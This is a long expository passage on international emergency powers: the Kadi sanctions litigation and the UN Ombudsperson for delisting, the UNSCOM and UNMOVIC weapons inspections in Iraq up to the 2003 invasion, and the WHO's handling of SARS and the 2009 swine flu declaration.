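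The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts (then called the Court of First Instance), dismissed both cases in September 2005. It reasoned that the regulation merely copied a Security Council resolution, so reviewing the regulation would mean indirectly reviewing the resolution, and that duties under the UN Charter prevailed over EU law. But it held that even the Security Council must respect *jus cogens*, the small set of rules from which no state may depart, such as the ban on torture. The court therefore tested the resolutions against those rules alone and found no breach, partly because the freeze was temporary and left money for living expenses.

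On 3 September 2008 the Court of Justice reversed this. It held that EU courts may not review a Security Council resolution, even against *jus cogens*, but must review every EU measure against the fundamental rights in the EU's own legal order, including a measure that carries out a resolution. This standard was much stricter than the one the General Court had applied to the resolutions. Kadi and the foundation did not know why they had been listed, so they could not answer the reasons and no judge could check them. The court found breaches of their rights to a defence, to judicial protection and to property, and annulled the regulation as far as it concerned them.

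The judgment did not remove Kadi from the UN list or declare him innocent, and states outside the EU still had to freeze his assets. The court left the European freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure before the money disappeared. Strictly speaking, the court never contradicted the Security Council. Once the annulment took effect, however, the Security Council would still require EU governments to freeze his assets, but EU law would no longer give them a basis for doing so.

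The Commission tried to repair the fault within those three months. It obtained a summary of reasons from the 1267 committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and put him back on the European list in November 2008. Kadi sued again. In September 2010 the General Court annulled the new measure, because the Commission had relied on the summary without any evidence for it and had observed Kadi's rights only superficially. The Commission, the Council of the EU and the United Kingdom appealed.

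The Court of Justice dismissed their appeals on 18 July 2013 and held that an EU listing can stand only if at least one of the stated reasons has a sufficiently solid basis in fact. The EU authorities must supply the evidence, if necessary by asking the UN committee for it, and judges may look at secret material that the listed person cannot see. If the authorities produce nothing, the court decides on the material it has. Some of the reasons given for listing Kadi were detailed enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for any of them. The UN committee had already taken him off its own list in October 2012.

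### Nada and Al-Dulimi

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is not an EU court, hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. It too examined what a government had done to carry out the resolutions, rather than the resolutions themselves.

Youssef Nada, a businessman in his seventies, lived in Campione, an Italian enclave of less than two square kilometres surrounded by Switzerland. Because of the travel ban, the Swiss authorities would not let him cross their territory, so for years he could hardly leave the enclave, even to see doctors. Swiss investigators had closed their case against him in 2005 for lack of evidence. In September 2012 the court found that Switzerland had violated his right to private and family life and his right to an effective remedy. It held that the Swiss authorities had some freedom in how they applied the ban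 but had not adapted it to his circumstances.

*Al-Dulimi* (2016) concerned a different list, of people and companies linked to Saddam Hussein's government. States had to freeze their assets and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. The Swiss courts had refused to examine whether an Iraqi businessman and his Panamanian company belonged on the list. The Strasbourg court held that the resolution did not clearly forbid national judges from checking whether a listing was arbitrary, and that Switzerland had therefore breached the right to a fair hearing. This reading allowed the court to avoid an open conflict with Article 103, but it would be much harder to apply to a future resolution that expressly excluded judicial review.

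### The Ombudsperson

The Security Council created the office of Ombudsperson in Resolution 1904 of December 2009, fifteen months after the Court of Justice's first judgment. The office examines requests from people and companies to be removed from the list. At first it could only give the committee its observations, and all fifteen members still had to agree to any removal.

Resolution 1989 of June 2011 reversed that rule. If the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the sanctions on that person end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree to keep them. A single member that disagrees can ask for the matter to go to the Security Council, where the permanent members have vetoes, and the sanctions then stay in force until the Council decides. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the name, it normally stays on the list.

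According to the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, a delisting request needs no lawyer or set format and may be in any language. The Ombudsperson's office then spends four months, or six with an extension, collecting information from governments. Next comes a dialogue of two to four months, during which the Ombudsperson usually travels to interview the applicant. He then sends the committee a report with a recommendation, and presents it in person after the members have read it. He must judge whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for the listing now, so someone who once helped al-Qaida but has since broken with it can succeed.

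The UN's *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) gives the dates of recent cases. Yassine Chekkouri's request reached the committee in June 2023. The Ombudsperson submitted his report in April 2024 and presented it on 21 June, and Chekkouri left the list on 23 August, fourteen months after his request. Refusals take less time after the presentation because a recommendation to keep a name involves no waiting period. The committee refused another applicant on the day of the presentation.

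The UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025) reports that 112 requests for removal from the ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida sanctions list had been accepted for review by 28 March 2025. The Security Council's sanctions committee had decided 105 of them through the full procedure, granting 72 and refusing 33. As a result, 67 individuals and 28 companies or other bodies had left the list. At least one more removal followed in June 2025, according to Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025), a repost of the UN announcement.

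Applicants used to succeed more often than they do now. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2016) reported 62 completed cases by the end of July 2016, with 12 refusals. Of the 43 cases decided between then and March 2025, the committee granted 22 and refused 21. The most likely reason is that the weakest listings from 2001 and 2002 came off the list first. Later Ombudspersons may also have been stricter, but outsiders cannot check this because the comprehensive reports are confidential.

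More than two thirds of applications have succeeded, so the remedy works in practice. This also suggests that the committee had kept many people on the list without a good current reason, although people with strong cases are presumably more likely to apply.

The office is still not a court. It cannot annul the original listing or award compensation for it, and it does not examine whether the committee was right at the time. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who became Ombudsperson in 2022, acknowledged in his 2024 report that the typical applicant "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". The procedure for new names has nevertheless improved. Charity & Security Network reports that a 2015 resolution requires the UN to notify the person's home state within three working days and publish a summary of the reasons immediately.

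The Ombudsperson also cannot make governments hand over evidence. In two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven states did not answer him. His office has 22 agreements or arrangements with states for access to classified information, but each state decides what to share. Since June 2024, however, applicants have received the report itself, with security-sensitive passages removed, instead of a summary.

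The Office of the Ombudsperson's independence is another weakness. Malanjum told the committee in 2023 that the Office's contracts and structure did not fully guarantee its independence, though he stressed that no party had ever approached him about the substance of a case (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2023). He worked on a consultant's contract whose length depended on the UN's budget. In the winter of 2024–25, a UN cash shortage forced him to cancel interviews in one case until travel money became available, and translation delays held up others. He resigned in March 2025, effective 1 October.

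The Office of the Ombudsperson depends heavily on one person. It had no Ombudsperson for most of the year between August 2017 and August 2018, and its total of completed cases rose from 73 to 74 in that time, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson (2017) and its report of the following year. Its present mandate runs until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*.

Finally, the Ombudsperson's office covers only one list, which now includes Islamic State as well as al-Qaida. In 2011 the Council moved the Taliban to a separate list that the office cannot review. People on that list and the UN's other lists have to use the focal point for delisting. The Council strengthened the focal point's mandate in July 2024, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024). It did not give those people access to an Ombudsperson.

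### Why the lists changed and the general laws did not

Kreuder-Sonnen uses this contrast to explain when emergency powers last. After the attacks of September 2001, the Security Council assumed powers to make law and to act against individuals. Its lawmaking power became entrenched, but states and courts forced it to roll back its power over individuals.

His explanation is about which side can persuade the wider audience of states, courts and the public. Those who gained from an emergency power defend it as proportionate against objections from those it burdens. The audience compares both sides' claims with what it can observe, which limits the arguments either side can make credibly. Three conditions matter most. A power is easier to defend if people still perceive an intense crisis, so that it seems necessary, and if there are clear signs that it works. It is harder to defend if it intrudes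 on rights that nearly everyone recognises, especially individual rights.

| | General laws (Resolutions 1373 and 1540) | The list of named suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Main period of dispute | 2004 | 2006 to 2012 |
| Perceived necessity | High, with terrorism still a dominant fear | Much lower than after the 2001 attacks |
| Rights affected | The sovereignty of states | An individual's right to a hearing and a remedy |
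| Position of the United States and most permanent members | Wanted to keep the power | Wanted to keep the power |
| Result | Ratchet | Rollback |

In the fourth row he answers the obvious rival explanation, that powerful states decide the outcome. If they did, both powers should have survived intact, because the same states supported both. Yet on the lists, a few non-governmental organisations gradually gained the support of a group of like-minded states, many lawyers, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe and the EU's highest court, and the Security Council gave way. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the rival explanation, because state power was the same in both cases and so cannot explain the difference between them.

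The permanent members' power helps explain how far the rollback went. They conceded a better procedure but kept the list. They can still take a recommendation they dislike to the Council, and the committee still adds names. In March 2026 it added a Ugandan woman whom it accuses of helping to finance Islamic State in Central Africa. The Council can also remove people from the list without the Ombudsperson when politics changes. *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2025), from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, reports that the Council removed Syria's transitional president and interior minister by its own resolution in 2025, and that delegates welcomed the help this would give the country's economy.

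The comparison also cannot rule out access to a court as the explanation. Kadi could sue because the EU had frozen his own money, whereas a state that disliked Resolution 1540 had no court to go to. Kreuder-Sonnen treats the Court of Justice as part of the coalition that won the argument, but an annulment takes effect whether or not anybody finds it persuasive. Intrusion on individuals and access to a court went together here, so either could have produced the result. The UN's other lists offer a partial test, because they intrude on individuals in much the same way but faced far less litigation, and the Council has given the people on them weaker remedies. That suggests access to a court mattered, although those lists mostly name political leaders and commanders in particular conflicts, who may attract less sympathy.

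The three conditions are also hard to separate. The dispute over the lists came after the one over Resolution 1540, once the sense of crisis had eased, and the lists were also more intrusive. Necessity alone does not seem decisive, since the Council unanimously renewed the 1540 Committee's mandate in 2022, long after the alarm of 2004 had faded. Effectiveness explains little of the difference between the two cases. Kreuder-Sonnen attributes that difference to the other two conditions, and nobody has shown how much terrorism either power prevented.

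In his book, he tests the theory on four more cases from the EU and the WHO, bringing the total to six. The WHO kept its new powers after SARS and lost some after swine flu, so the variation also occurs outside the Security Council. But six cases from three organisations are very few for testing a theory with three conditions and at least two serious rival theories.

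## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

Resolutions 1373 and 1540 rely on each government to police its own territory, but in Iraq the Security Council sent inspectors. They could enter any building without notice, question scientists, copy documents and destroy the weapons they found. The Council has never given inspectors more authority over a state. Iraq accepted the inspectors because it had just lost the Gulf War. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, mainly over weapons it no longer had.

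### The ceasefire terms

In early 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait under UN Security Council Resolution 678, which had authorized "all necessary means". On 3 April the Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set the terms of the ceasefire. Twelve members voted for it, Cuba voted against, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained. Iraq's foreign minister called the text unjust and an assault on his country's sovereignty, but accepted it three days later.

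Iraq had to give up all chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, together with the laboratories and factories that made them. It also had to renounce nuclear weapons and hand over any nuclear material usable in them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Within fifteen days it had to declare the location, amount and type of everything covered. The IAEA would then check the nuclear declarations on site, and a new United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) would check the rest. UNSCOM could also choose undeclared sites for its own teams and the IAEA's to inspect. Long-term monitoring would follow, and the resolution set no end date for it.

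Sanctions were supposed to give Iraq a reason to cooperate. The embargo on its exports, chiefly oil, would lapse once the Council had approved a compensation scheme for the war's victims and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. Any permanent member could therefore keep the embargo in place by withholding its agreement. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said publicly that disarmament alone would not be enough to end sanctions. UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007), an official history by the inspectors, suggests that Iraq had come to expect sanctions to continue however much it cooperated, which would have removed its main peaceful incentive to do so.

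### The inspectors' powers

Nobody had carried out inspections like these before. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 1991 governments were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. The resolution itself said little about daily practice, so the UN and Iraq settled the inspectors' rights in an exchange of letters that May. Inspectors could:

- enter any location, declared or not, without notice, and move freely into, out of and around Iraq
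- examine and copy records, photograph anything and interview people
- take samples of any kind and send them abroad for analysis
- photograph sites from the air and use their own radio and satellite links
- choose where to destroy weapons and build the facilities for it

UNSCOM later installed cameras and sensors in factories that could have made weapons. From 1996 it also checked imports with both civilian and military uses, at the border and at the firms that received them.

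Iraq tested these rights from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. That September, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, IAEA inspectors found a large collection of documents on Iraq's attempt to build nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq held them in the car park for four days. The inspectors had a legal right to the documents, but Iraq released the team with them only after the Council's president threatened forcible enforcement action by its members.

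### What the inspectors found and destroyed

By March 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 operational long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 3,000 tonnes of the chemicals needed to make it (UNSCOM 1998). It had also destroyed Al-Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological weapons. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, reports that sixteen buildings in Iraq's nuclear programme were also destroyed and a uranium mine was sealed. Most of this work was complete by 1996.

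The inspectors also found things that Iraq had tried to hide, including evidence of VX, a nerve agent. The United Nations (2005) describes how they questioned defectors, compared Iraq's purchases with what its former suppliers told them, and inspected the sites. They dug up fragments of missile warheads that Iraq had secretly destroyed. Laboratories found traces of decomposed VX on some fragments, although Iraq had said that these warheads never held any chemical agent.

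UNSCOM had much less success when it relied on what Iraq told it. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who had run Iraq's weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Iraq then led UNSCOM's chairman to a chicken farm where a large store of weapons documents lay hidden. UNSCOM learned that Iraq had seriously misled it for four years, and it had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council. UNSCOM had exposed part of the deception through its own investigations before Kamel left. It had warned the Council about a biological weapons programme in December 1994 and forced Iraq to admit to one in July 1995.

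Iraq had also secretly destroyed many weapons itself in 1991. In March 1992 it admitted to destroying 92 missiles and more than 24,000 chemical munitions this way. It had disarmed further than it had declared, but it had also destroyed the best proof of what it once had. The Slovenian and Dutch ambassadors asked the Council's president to circulate UNSCOM's last full account, which lists the resulting gaps (Türk and van Walsum, 1999, *Letter Dated 27 January 1999*). Iraq said that it had lost 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas and that the gas would have decayed by then. Inspectors then found a dozen similar shells whose contents were still at least 94 per cent pure. A document they discovered in July 1998 indicated that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it claimed. Iraqi officials took the document from the chief inspector and did not return it.

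In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned weapons or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the resolutions put the burden on Iraq, which had to disclose everything before inspectors could verify it. This rule was sensible because Iraq controlled the evidence. But it also meant that a weapon could stay on UNSCOM's list of unresolved items whether Iraq had kept it or destroyed it without a record. Some governments later treated the list as a list of weapons that Iraq still had.

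### Spying and the breakdown of 1998

UNSCOM depended heavily on governments. In 1998, more than forty of the sixty or so people in its office were experts on loan from states, which also provided aircraft, communications equipment, laboratories and intelligence. UNMOVIC concedes that it was sometimes difficult to show that the borrowed staff answered only to UNSCOM.

This became more dangerous after 1995, when UNSCOM began to investigate how Iraq hid its weapons. The investigation led to the Special Republican Guard and the intelligence services, which also protected Saddam Hussein. Anyone who learned how these units moved weapons could also learn how to attack the government. The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, summarised press reports from January 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work in this way and that the information helped it choose bombing targets.

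Gellman (1999) reported in the *Washington Post* that American intelligence had eavesdropped on the Iraqi military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, explains that technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment they installed to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. The *Post* story relied on unnamed officials, and both of UNSCOM's chairmen denied knowing of such an operation. However, CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reports that a White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but insisted that all of it was meant to help UNSCOM.

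Iraq expelled UNSCOM's American inspectors in November 1997. In February 1998 it promised Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, full access, with special procedures for eight presidential sites. In August it suspended cooperation and demanded an end to the oil embargo, and on 31 October it stopped all of UNSCOM's work. Under threat of air strikes, it promised in November to cooperate again. On 15 December *The Iraq Crisis* (Butler, 1998), a report by UNSCOM's chairman, assessed whether Iraq had kept that promise, and Annan told the Security Council that UNSCOM had not received full cooperation. The inspectors left the next day. American and British aircraft then bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq refused to let the inspectors return.

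### UNMOVIC

In early 1999, a panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed what remained of the inspection effort. According to Springer, it found that inspectors had eliminated most of Iraq's banned programmes, but that important gaps remained, especially in biological weapons. It recommended monitoring that was, if anything, more intrusive, with UN employees replacing experts on loan wherever possible. The panel's support for inspections is unsurprising, since fourteen of its twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

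The Security Council took up much of this advice in Resolution 1284 of December 1999, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and required the new body's staff to be international civil servants, who may not take instructions from any government. UNMOVIC bought most of its own equipment and trained inspectors from more than fifty countries. It accepted intelligence from governments but gave none in return. UNSCOM had sometimes relied on a single national laboratory to test samples and had given Iraq no share of them, which made the results easy to dispute. UNMOVIC arranged for at least two laboratories to test each sample, with one portion for Iraq and another kept in reserve.

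These rules dealt with the spying problem, but they did not get inspectors into Iraq. Eleven Council members voted for the resolution, and three of the five permanent members (China, France and Russia) abstained, as did Malaysia (United Nations, 1999). The Council offered to suspend sanctions in return for cooperation, but Iraq kept UNMOVIC out for nearly three years. It agreed to inspections in September 2002, when the United States was openly preparing for war.

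### Resolution 1441

The Arms Control Association's chronology *Disarming Saddam* notes that President George W. Bush's administration wanted a resolution that would demand full access and authorise force if Iraq refused. Resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002, demanded full access but did not authorise force.

The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), a press release containing the full text of the resolution and the speeches, sets out the powers inspectors now had. They could enter presidential palaces like any other site, halt all movement around a place before searching it, and decide on their own what to destroy. They could also demand the names of everyone who had worked on the weapons programmes, and interview people in private or take them and their families abroad for the interview.

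The Council held that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations and gave it a final opportunity to comply. Any false statement or failure to cooperate would be a further breach. The inspectors would report it, and the Council would meet "to consider the situation". The members reached agreement by leaving open whether the Council then had to take another decision before anyone used force. The American ambassador said that the resolution contained no "hidden triggers", but that it did not stop any state from defending itself or enforcing earlier resolutions. His British colleague promised that the matter would return to the Council for discussion. Mexico's delegate said that force required the Council's prior and explicit authorisation, and Syria voted in favour after receiving assurances that nobody would use the resolution as a pretext to attack.

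### The claims of February 2003

Inspectors returned in late November. By mid-February, UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, had reported more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice and nearly all with prompt access. Both sides could cite his reports. In January he had said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and its declaration of some 12,000 pages had left most of the old questions unanswered. But his teams found no stockpiles. They found a missile, the Al Samoud 2, that had flown farther than 150 kilometres in tests, and they destroyed about 65 of them before the war, according to the Project on Defense Alternatives.

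On 5 February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented his government's case to the Security Council with satellite photographs and intercepted conversations. He described his claims as facts based on solid intelligence. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large team sent by the American, British and Australian governments to find the weapons, investigated the same claims.

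| Powell's claim | What inspectors reported before the war | What the Iraq Survey Group concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agent | Much was unaccounted for, but that did not prove it existed | No stockpiles, only a small number of old munitions from before 1991 |
| Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories | No evidence of banned work in the vehicles they examined | No evidence of such laboratories |
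| Iraq bought aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | No evidence of any purpose except rockets | The tubes were for rockets, and the nuclear weapons programme had ended in 1991 |

The claim about mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball. The CIA could not question him itself until 2004, and he later admitted that he had made the story up. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents about an alleged Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA examined them, and on 7 March its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they were not authentic.

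The same day, Blix said that he needed months, not weeks or years, to complete the key remaining tasks. The United States, Britain and Spain had proposed a resolution that would have given Iraq until 17 March. France threatened a veto and the sponsors never secured the nine votes they needed, so they withdrew the draft on 17 March. The inspectors left Iraq the next day, and the invasion began two days later. Britain's government argued that Iraq's breach of the ceasefire had revived the permission to use force in Resolution 678. Many international lawyers rejected this argument, and in 2004 Annan called the war illegal, but no court with power over the invading states ever ruled on whether it was legal.

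The Survey Group's final report appeared in October 2004 under Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production, although Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild some of his programmes once sanctions ended. This is strong evidence that the inspections had worked, since the team had a strong motive to find weapons and controlled the country while it searched. Inspections may not have been enough on their own, because sanctions also made parts hard to buy. But UNMOVIC notes that Iraq resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when sanctions were still in place and the inspectors were gone.

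The success of the inspections in Iraq seems hard to repeat in a state that has not lost a war. Iraq let inspectors in under the 1991 ceasefire and again in 2002 under threat of invasion, but shut them out when the Security Council's permanent members were divided. Better staffing rules made UNMOVIC more trustworthy than UNSCOM, but they could not replace the pressure that made Iraq admit inspectors.

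The case for war was mistaken, but none of the bodies that might have stopped the invasion did so. The inspectors tested parts of the case but had no power over the American and British governments. The Security Council declined to authorise an invasion but could not prevent two of its permanent members from carrying one out. The US Congress and the British House of Commons could have refused, but Congress voted to authorise force in October 2002, before inspections resumed, and both relied largely on intelligence that their own governments had selected. Neither government had to show even one well-founded reason before invading Iraq, although the EU's highest court later required one for freezing Yassin Kadi's bank account.

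More time would probably have weakened the case for war further, because the inspectors were refuting specific claims within weeks. But it might not have settled whether Iraq still had weapons. Several governments that opposed the war also suspected that Iraq had kept some, and Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have proved them wrong.

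## The World Health Organization in SARS and swine flu

The WHO, the UN's health agency, cannot use Chapter VII. It cannot impose sanctions, and unlike the teams the Security Council sent to Iraq, it has no right to inspect a country against its will. In 2003 its staff nevertheless went beyond the rules to fight SARS, then a new disease, and two years later the member states wrote much of what the staff had done into international law. The WHO first used the resulting emergency powers in 2009, against swine flu. That outbreak turned out much milder than the WHO had feared, and European parliamentarians accused the agency of causing a great waste of public money.

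### The rules before 2003

The WHO's constitution allows the World Health Assembly, where all member states sit, to adopt regulations against the international spread of disease. Unlike a treaty, these regulations bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, so new rules can take effect almost everywhere within a year or two.

The first International Health Regulations, of 1969, covered only six diseases, and later amendments cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to the Pan American Health Organization's news release *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). The regulations also limited what other countries could do to travellers and cargo from an infected area, so that trade could continue.

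The WHO could issue recommendations only after the affected state had reported an outbreak. States often failed to report because the news could damage their trade and prestige. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen describe the result as a national veto in practice. During the 1990s, as HIV spread and health officials worried about other new infections, WHO staff began to follow outbreak reports from professional networks on the internet. The World Health Assembly asked for new regulations in 1995. Negotiators then tried to define in advance which unknown diseases would count as emergencies and what the WHO could recommend against them, but they made little progress.

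### SARS

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a previously unknown form of pneumonia, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and reached some thirty countries. About 8,000 people fell ill and nearly 800 died. The disease was not on any list of those that states had to report to the WHO. The Chinese authorities at first denied the outbreak, and the WHO learned of it from other sources. In March 2003 the WHO issued its first global alert, and its director-general, Gro Harlem Brundtland, called SARS a worldwide health threat.

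The WHO then broke with its custom of not criticising member states in public. It accused China of withholding information, and in April WHO experts in Beijing publicly questioned the official figures. A few days later the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing and raised the city's case count about ninefold. The government was also under pressure because a Chinese military doctor had already told foreign journalists about hidden patients.

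In April the WHO also began advising travellers to postpone trips to the worst affected places, starting with Hong Kong and Guangdong province and later adding Beijing and Toronto. It had no mandate for such warnings, which threatened airlines, hotels and trade fairs. The governments concerned protested but also worked to meet the WHO's criteria for lifting the warnings, and Canada got the one for Toronto withdrawn within a week. The WHO could not force Canada to do anything, but it could influence what millions of travellers and their employers regarded as safe.

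Scholars disagree about whether, and how far, the organisation exceeded its powers. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen cite three readings: that it went only slightly beyond its powers, that it largely escaped its members' control, and that its constitution, interpreted in light of its purpose, permitted everything it did. In May 2003, during the outbreak, the member states in the Assembly asked the director-general to use unofficial reports and to alert the world when necessary, after informing the government concerned.

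In July the WHO announced that SARS was contained. It published several accounts that credited its own response and presented the disease as a model of threats to come. Its alerts probably helped, because hospitals far from China knew what to look for. But SARS was unusually easy to contain, because it was not highly contagious and patients mostly infected others once they were visibly ill, so hospitals could stop its spread by isolating them. One success against such a virus was weak evidence of how well the same powers would work against influenza, which people can pass on before they feel sick.

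### What the 2005 regulations made permanent

The Assembly adopted new International Health Regulations in May 2005, and they came into force in June 2007. They gave a legal basis to most of what the WHO had improvised.

| | Rules in force in 2003 | What the WHO did about SARS | Regulations of 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases | Cholera, plague and yellow fever | Acted against an unknown disease | Any event that could become an international emergency |
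| Information | Reports from the affected state | Used unofficial sources | Unofficial sources allowed, but the WHO must ask the state to verify them |
| Disclosure | No power to overrule a silent government | Criticised China in public | The WHO may inform other states if the affected state refuses to cooperate and the risk justifies it |
| Travel and trade | Fixed limits on measures against listed diseases | Warned travellers away from named places | Temporary recommendations, which do not bind states |

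Under these regulations the director-general can declare a Public Health Emergency of International Concern. Article 1 defines this as an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Article 12 requires her to consider the affected state's information, scientific evidence, the risk of spread and the advice of an Emergency Committee. She also consults the affected state, but if they do not agree within 48 hours, she can declare the emergency after hearing the committee.

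The director-general also has considerable influence over the emergency committee. Under Article 47 the director-general keeps a roster of experts, to which each state may add one name, and under Article 48 selects the committee's members mainly from that roster. Article 49 lets the affected state present its views but leaves the final decision to the director-general, who therefore both declares the emergency and chooses the recommendations that follow. Adam Kamradt-Scott, who studies the politics of global health, regards the duty to consult as a significant check. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen call it very weak, and later practice supports them. In July 2022 nine members of the committee on mpox opposed declaring an emergency and six favoured it, but the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared one.

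Under the regulations, the director-general's temporary recommendations lapse after three months unless she renews them, and she must take account of human rights and avoid needless interference with trade. A state may go further than she advises if it explains its reasons, and the regulations contain no penalty for a state that ignores her. The power to declare an emergency is still considerable, because governments, donors and companies tie their own decisions to the declaration.

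### Swine flu

In the spring of 2009, Mexico and the United States reported infections with H1N1, a new influenza virus that had come from pigs and was killing an unusual number of young adults. On 25 April, the WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared the first emergency under the 2005 International Health Regulations.

The WHO also had a separate six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, set out in its planning guidance rather than the regulations. By May the scale was at phase five, meaning a pandemic was imminent. Phase six required sustained outbreaks in a second of the WHO's six regions. Chan declared phase six on 11 June, when 74 countries and territories had confirmed cases.

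Weeks before that, the WHO had changed its published description of a pandemic. *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, prints both versions. Until 4 May, the WHO's website described a pandemic as occurring when a new virus caused epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Afterwards, it described a worldwide epidemic that could be mild or severe. A spokeswoman said the old wording had been an error. The WHO maintained that it had never changed the basic definition, only the description of the phases.

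The phases in the WHO's 2005 plan already depended on how a virus was spreading, not on how many people it killed, so the website had probably been inconsistent with the plan all along. If so, correcting it made less difference to the decision to declare a pandemic than critics supposed, although they may have been right that the WHO relaxed its criteria in order to declare one. Making the correction without explanation in the middle of an outbreak was still a serious mistake, because most people, including many doctors, understood a pandemic to be something deadly.

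After a scare over bird flu, a number of governments signed contracts in 2006 and 2007 that reserved vaccine for the next pandemic. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, relying on the lawyer Abigail Deshman, report that 22 European governments had advance purchase agreements that depended on the declaration of a pandemic. The WHO's declaration directly activated 11 of these agreements, and those governments then had to buy vaccine whether or not their own experts thought it necessary. In a survey, 17 of 27 European governments ranked the WHO's alert as the second most important reason for their purchases, after scientific assessments, which drew partly on the WHO.

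France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and later cancelled 50 million. By March 2010 it had vaccinated only 5.7 million people, and its bill came to €365 million. The British health department had spoken of about 65,000 deaths, but by January 2010 Britain had counted 360. Poland bought no large stock. Its health minister, Ewa Kopacz, objected that the manufacturers wanted the government to take responsibility for all side effects and were charging two or three times the price of seasonal vaccine. Poland's choice shows that the WHO's declaration did not compel a state to buy vaccine if it had not already committed itself to doing so. The other countries were bound mainly by contracts that their own governments had signed.

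Poorer countries, by contrast, were short of vaccine. *The Public Health Response to 2009 H1N1* describes a few manufacturers racing to make it, some already committed to particular governments, while most governments had no such access. Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010) reports that in April 2010 rich states were disposing of surplus vaccine while poor ones were still waiting for theirs.

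### The secret committee and the WHO's defence

Chan had taken the advice of an Emergency Committee of 16 experts. The WHO named only the chair, saying it wanted to protect the other members' privacy and shield them from pressure by companies and interest groups. Members had to declare their interests to the WHO, but nobody outside the organization could examine the declarations. In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* reported that scientists who had helped write earlier WHO guidance on influenza drugs had taken fees from the drugs' manufacturers. The WHO published the committee's names that August, when Chan declared the pandemic over. Many members turned out to have close ties to companies that had profited from the pandemic.

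Such ties do not show that anyone gave dishonest advice. Influenza is a small field, and the people who know most about vaccines have often worked with those who make them. Chan told a review in September 2010 that she had never seen "a shred of evidence" that industry profits influenced the WHO's decisions (*Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds*, Intellectual Property Watch, 2010). But outsiders could not check such assurances while the names were secret, and the secrecy did the WHO more harm than publishing the names early would have done.

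The WHO's defence of the decision itself was stronger. Keiji Fukuda, Chan's adviser on influenza, told the Parliamentary Assembly that officials in an emergency must often decide under great scientific uncertainty. He preferred a moderate pandemic with plenty of vaccine to a severe one with too little. Manufacturers need months to produce a vaccine, so a government that waits for proof of severity will get the vaccine too late. The virus might also have mutated into a more dangerous form. The WHO pointed out that it had consistently described the pandemic as moderate.

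The death toll was also higher than it looked at the time. Flynn's report gives about 17,900 laboratory-confirmed deaths up to April 2010. In 2012, researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that the virus had killed more than 280,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. That is within the range of an ordinary influenza season, but the victims were much younger than usual.

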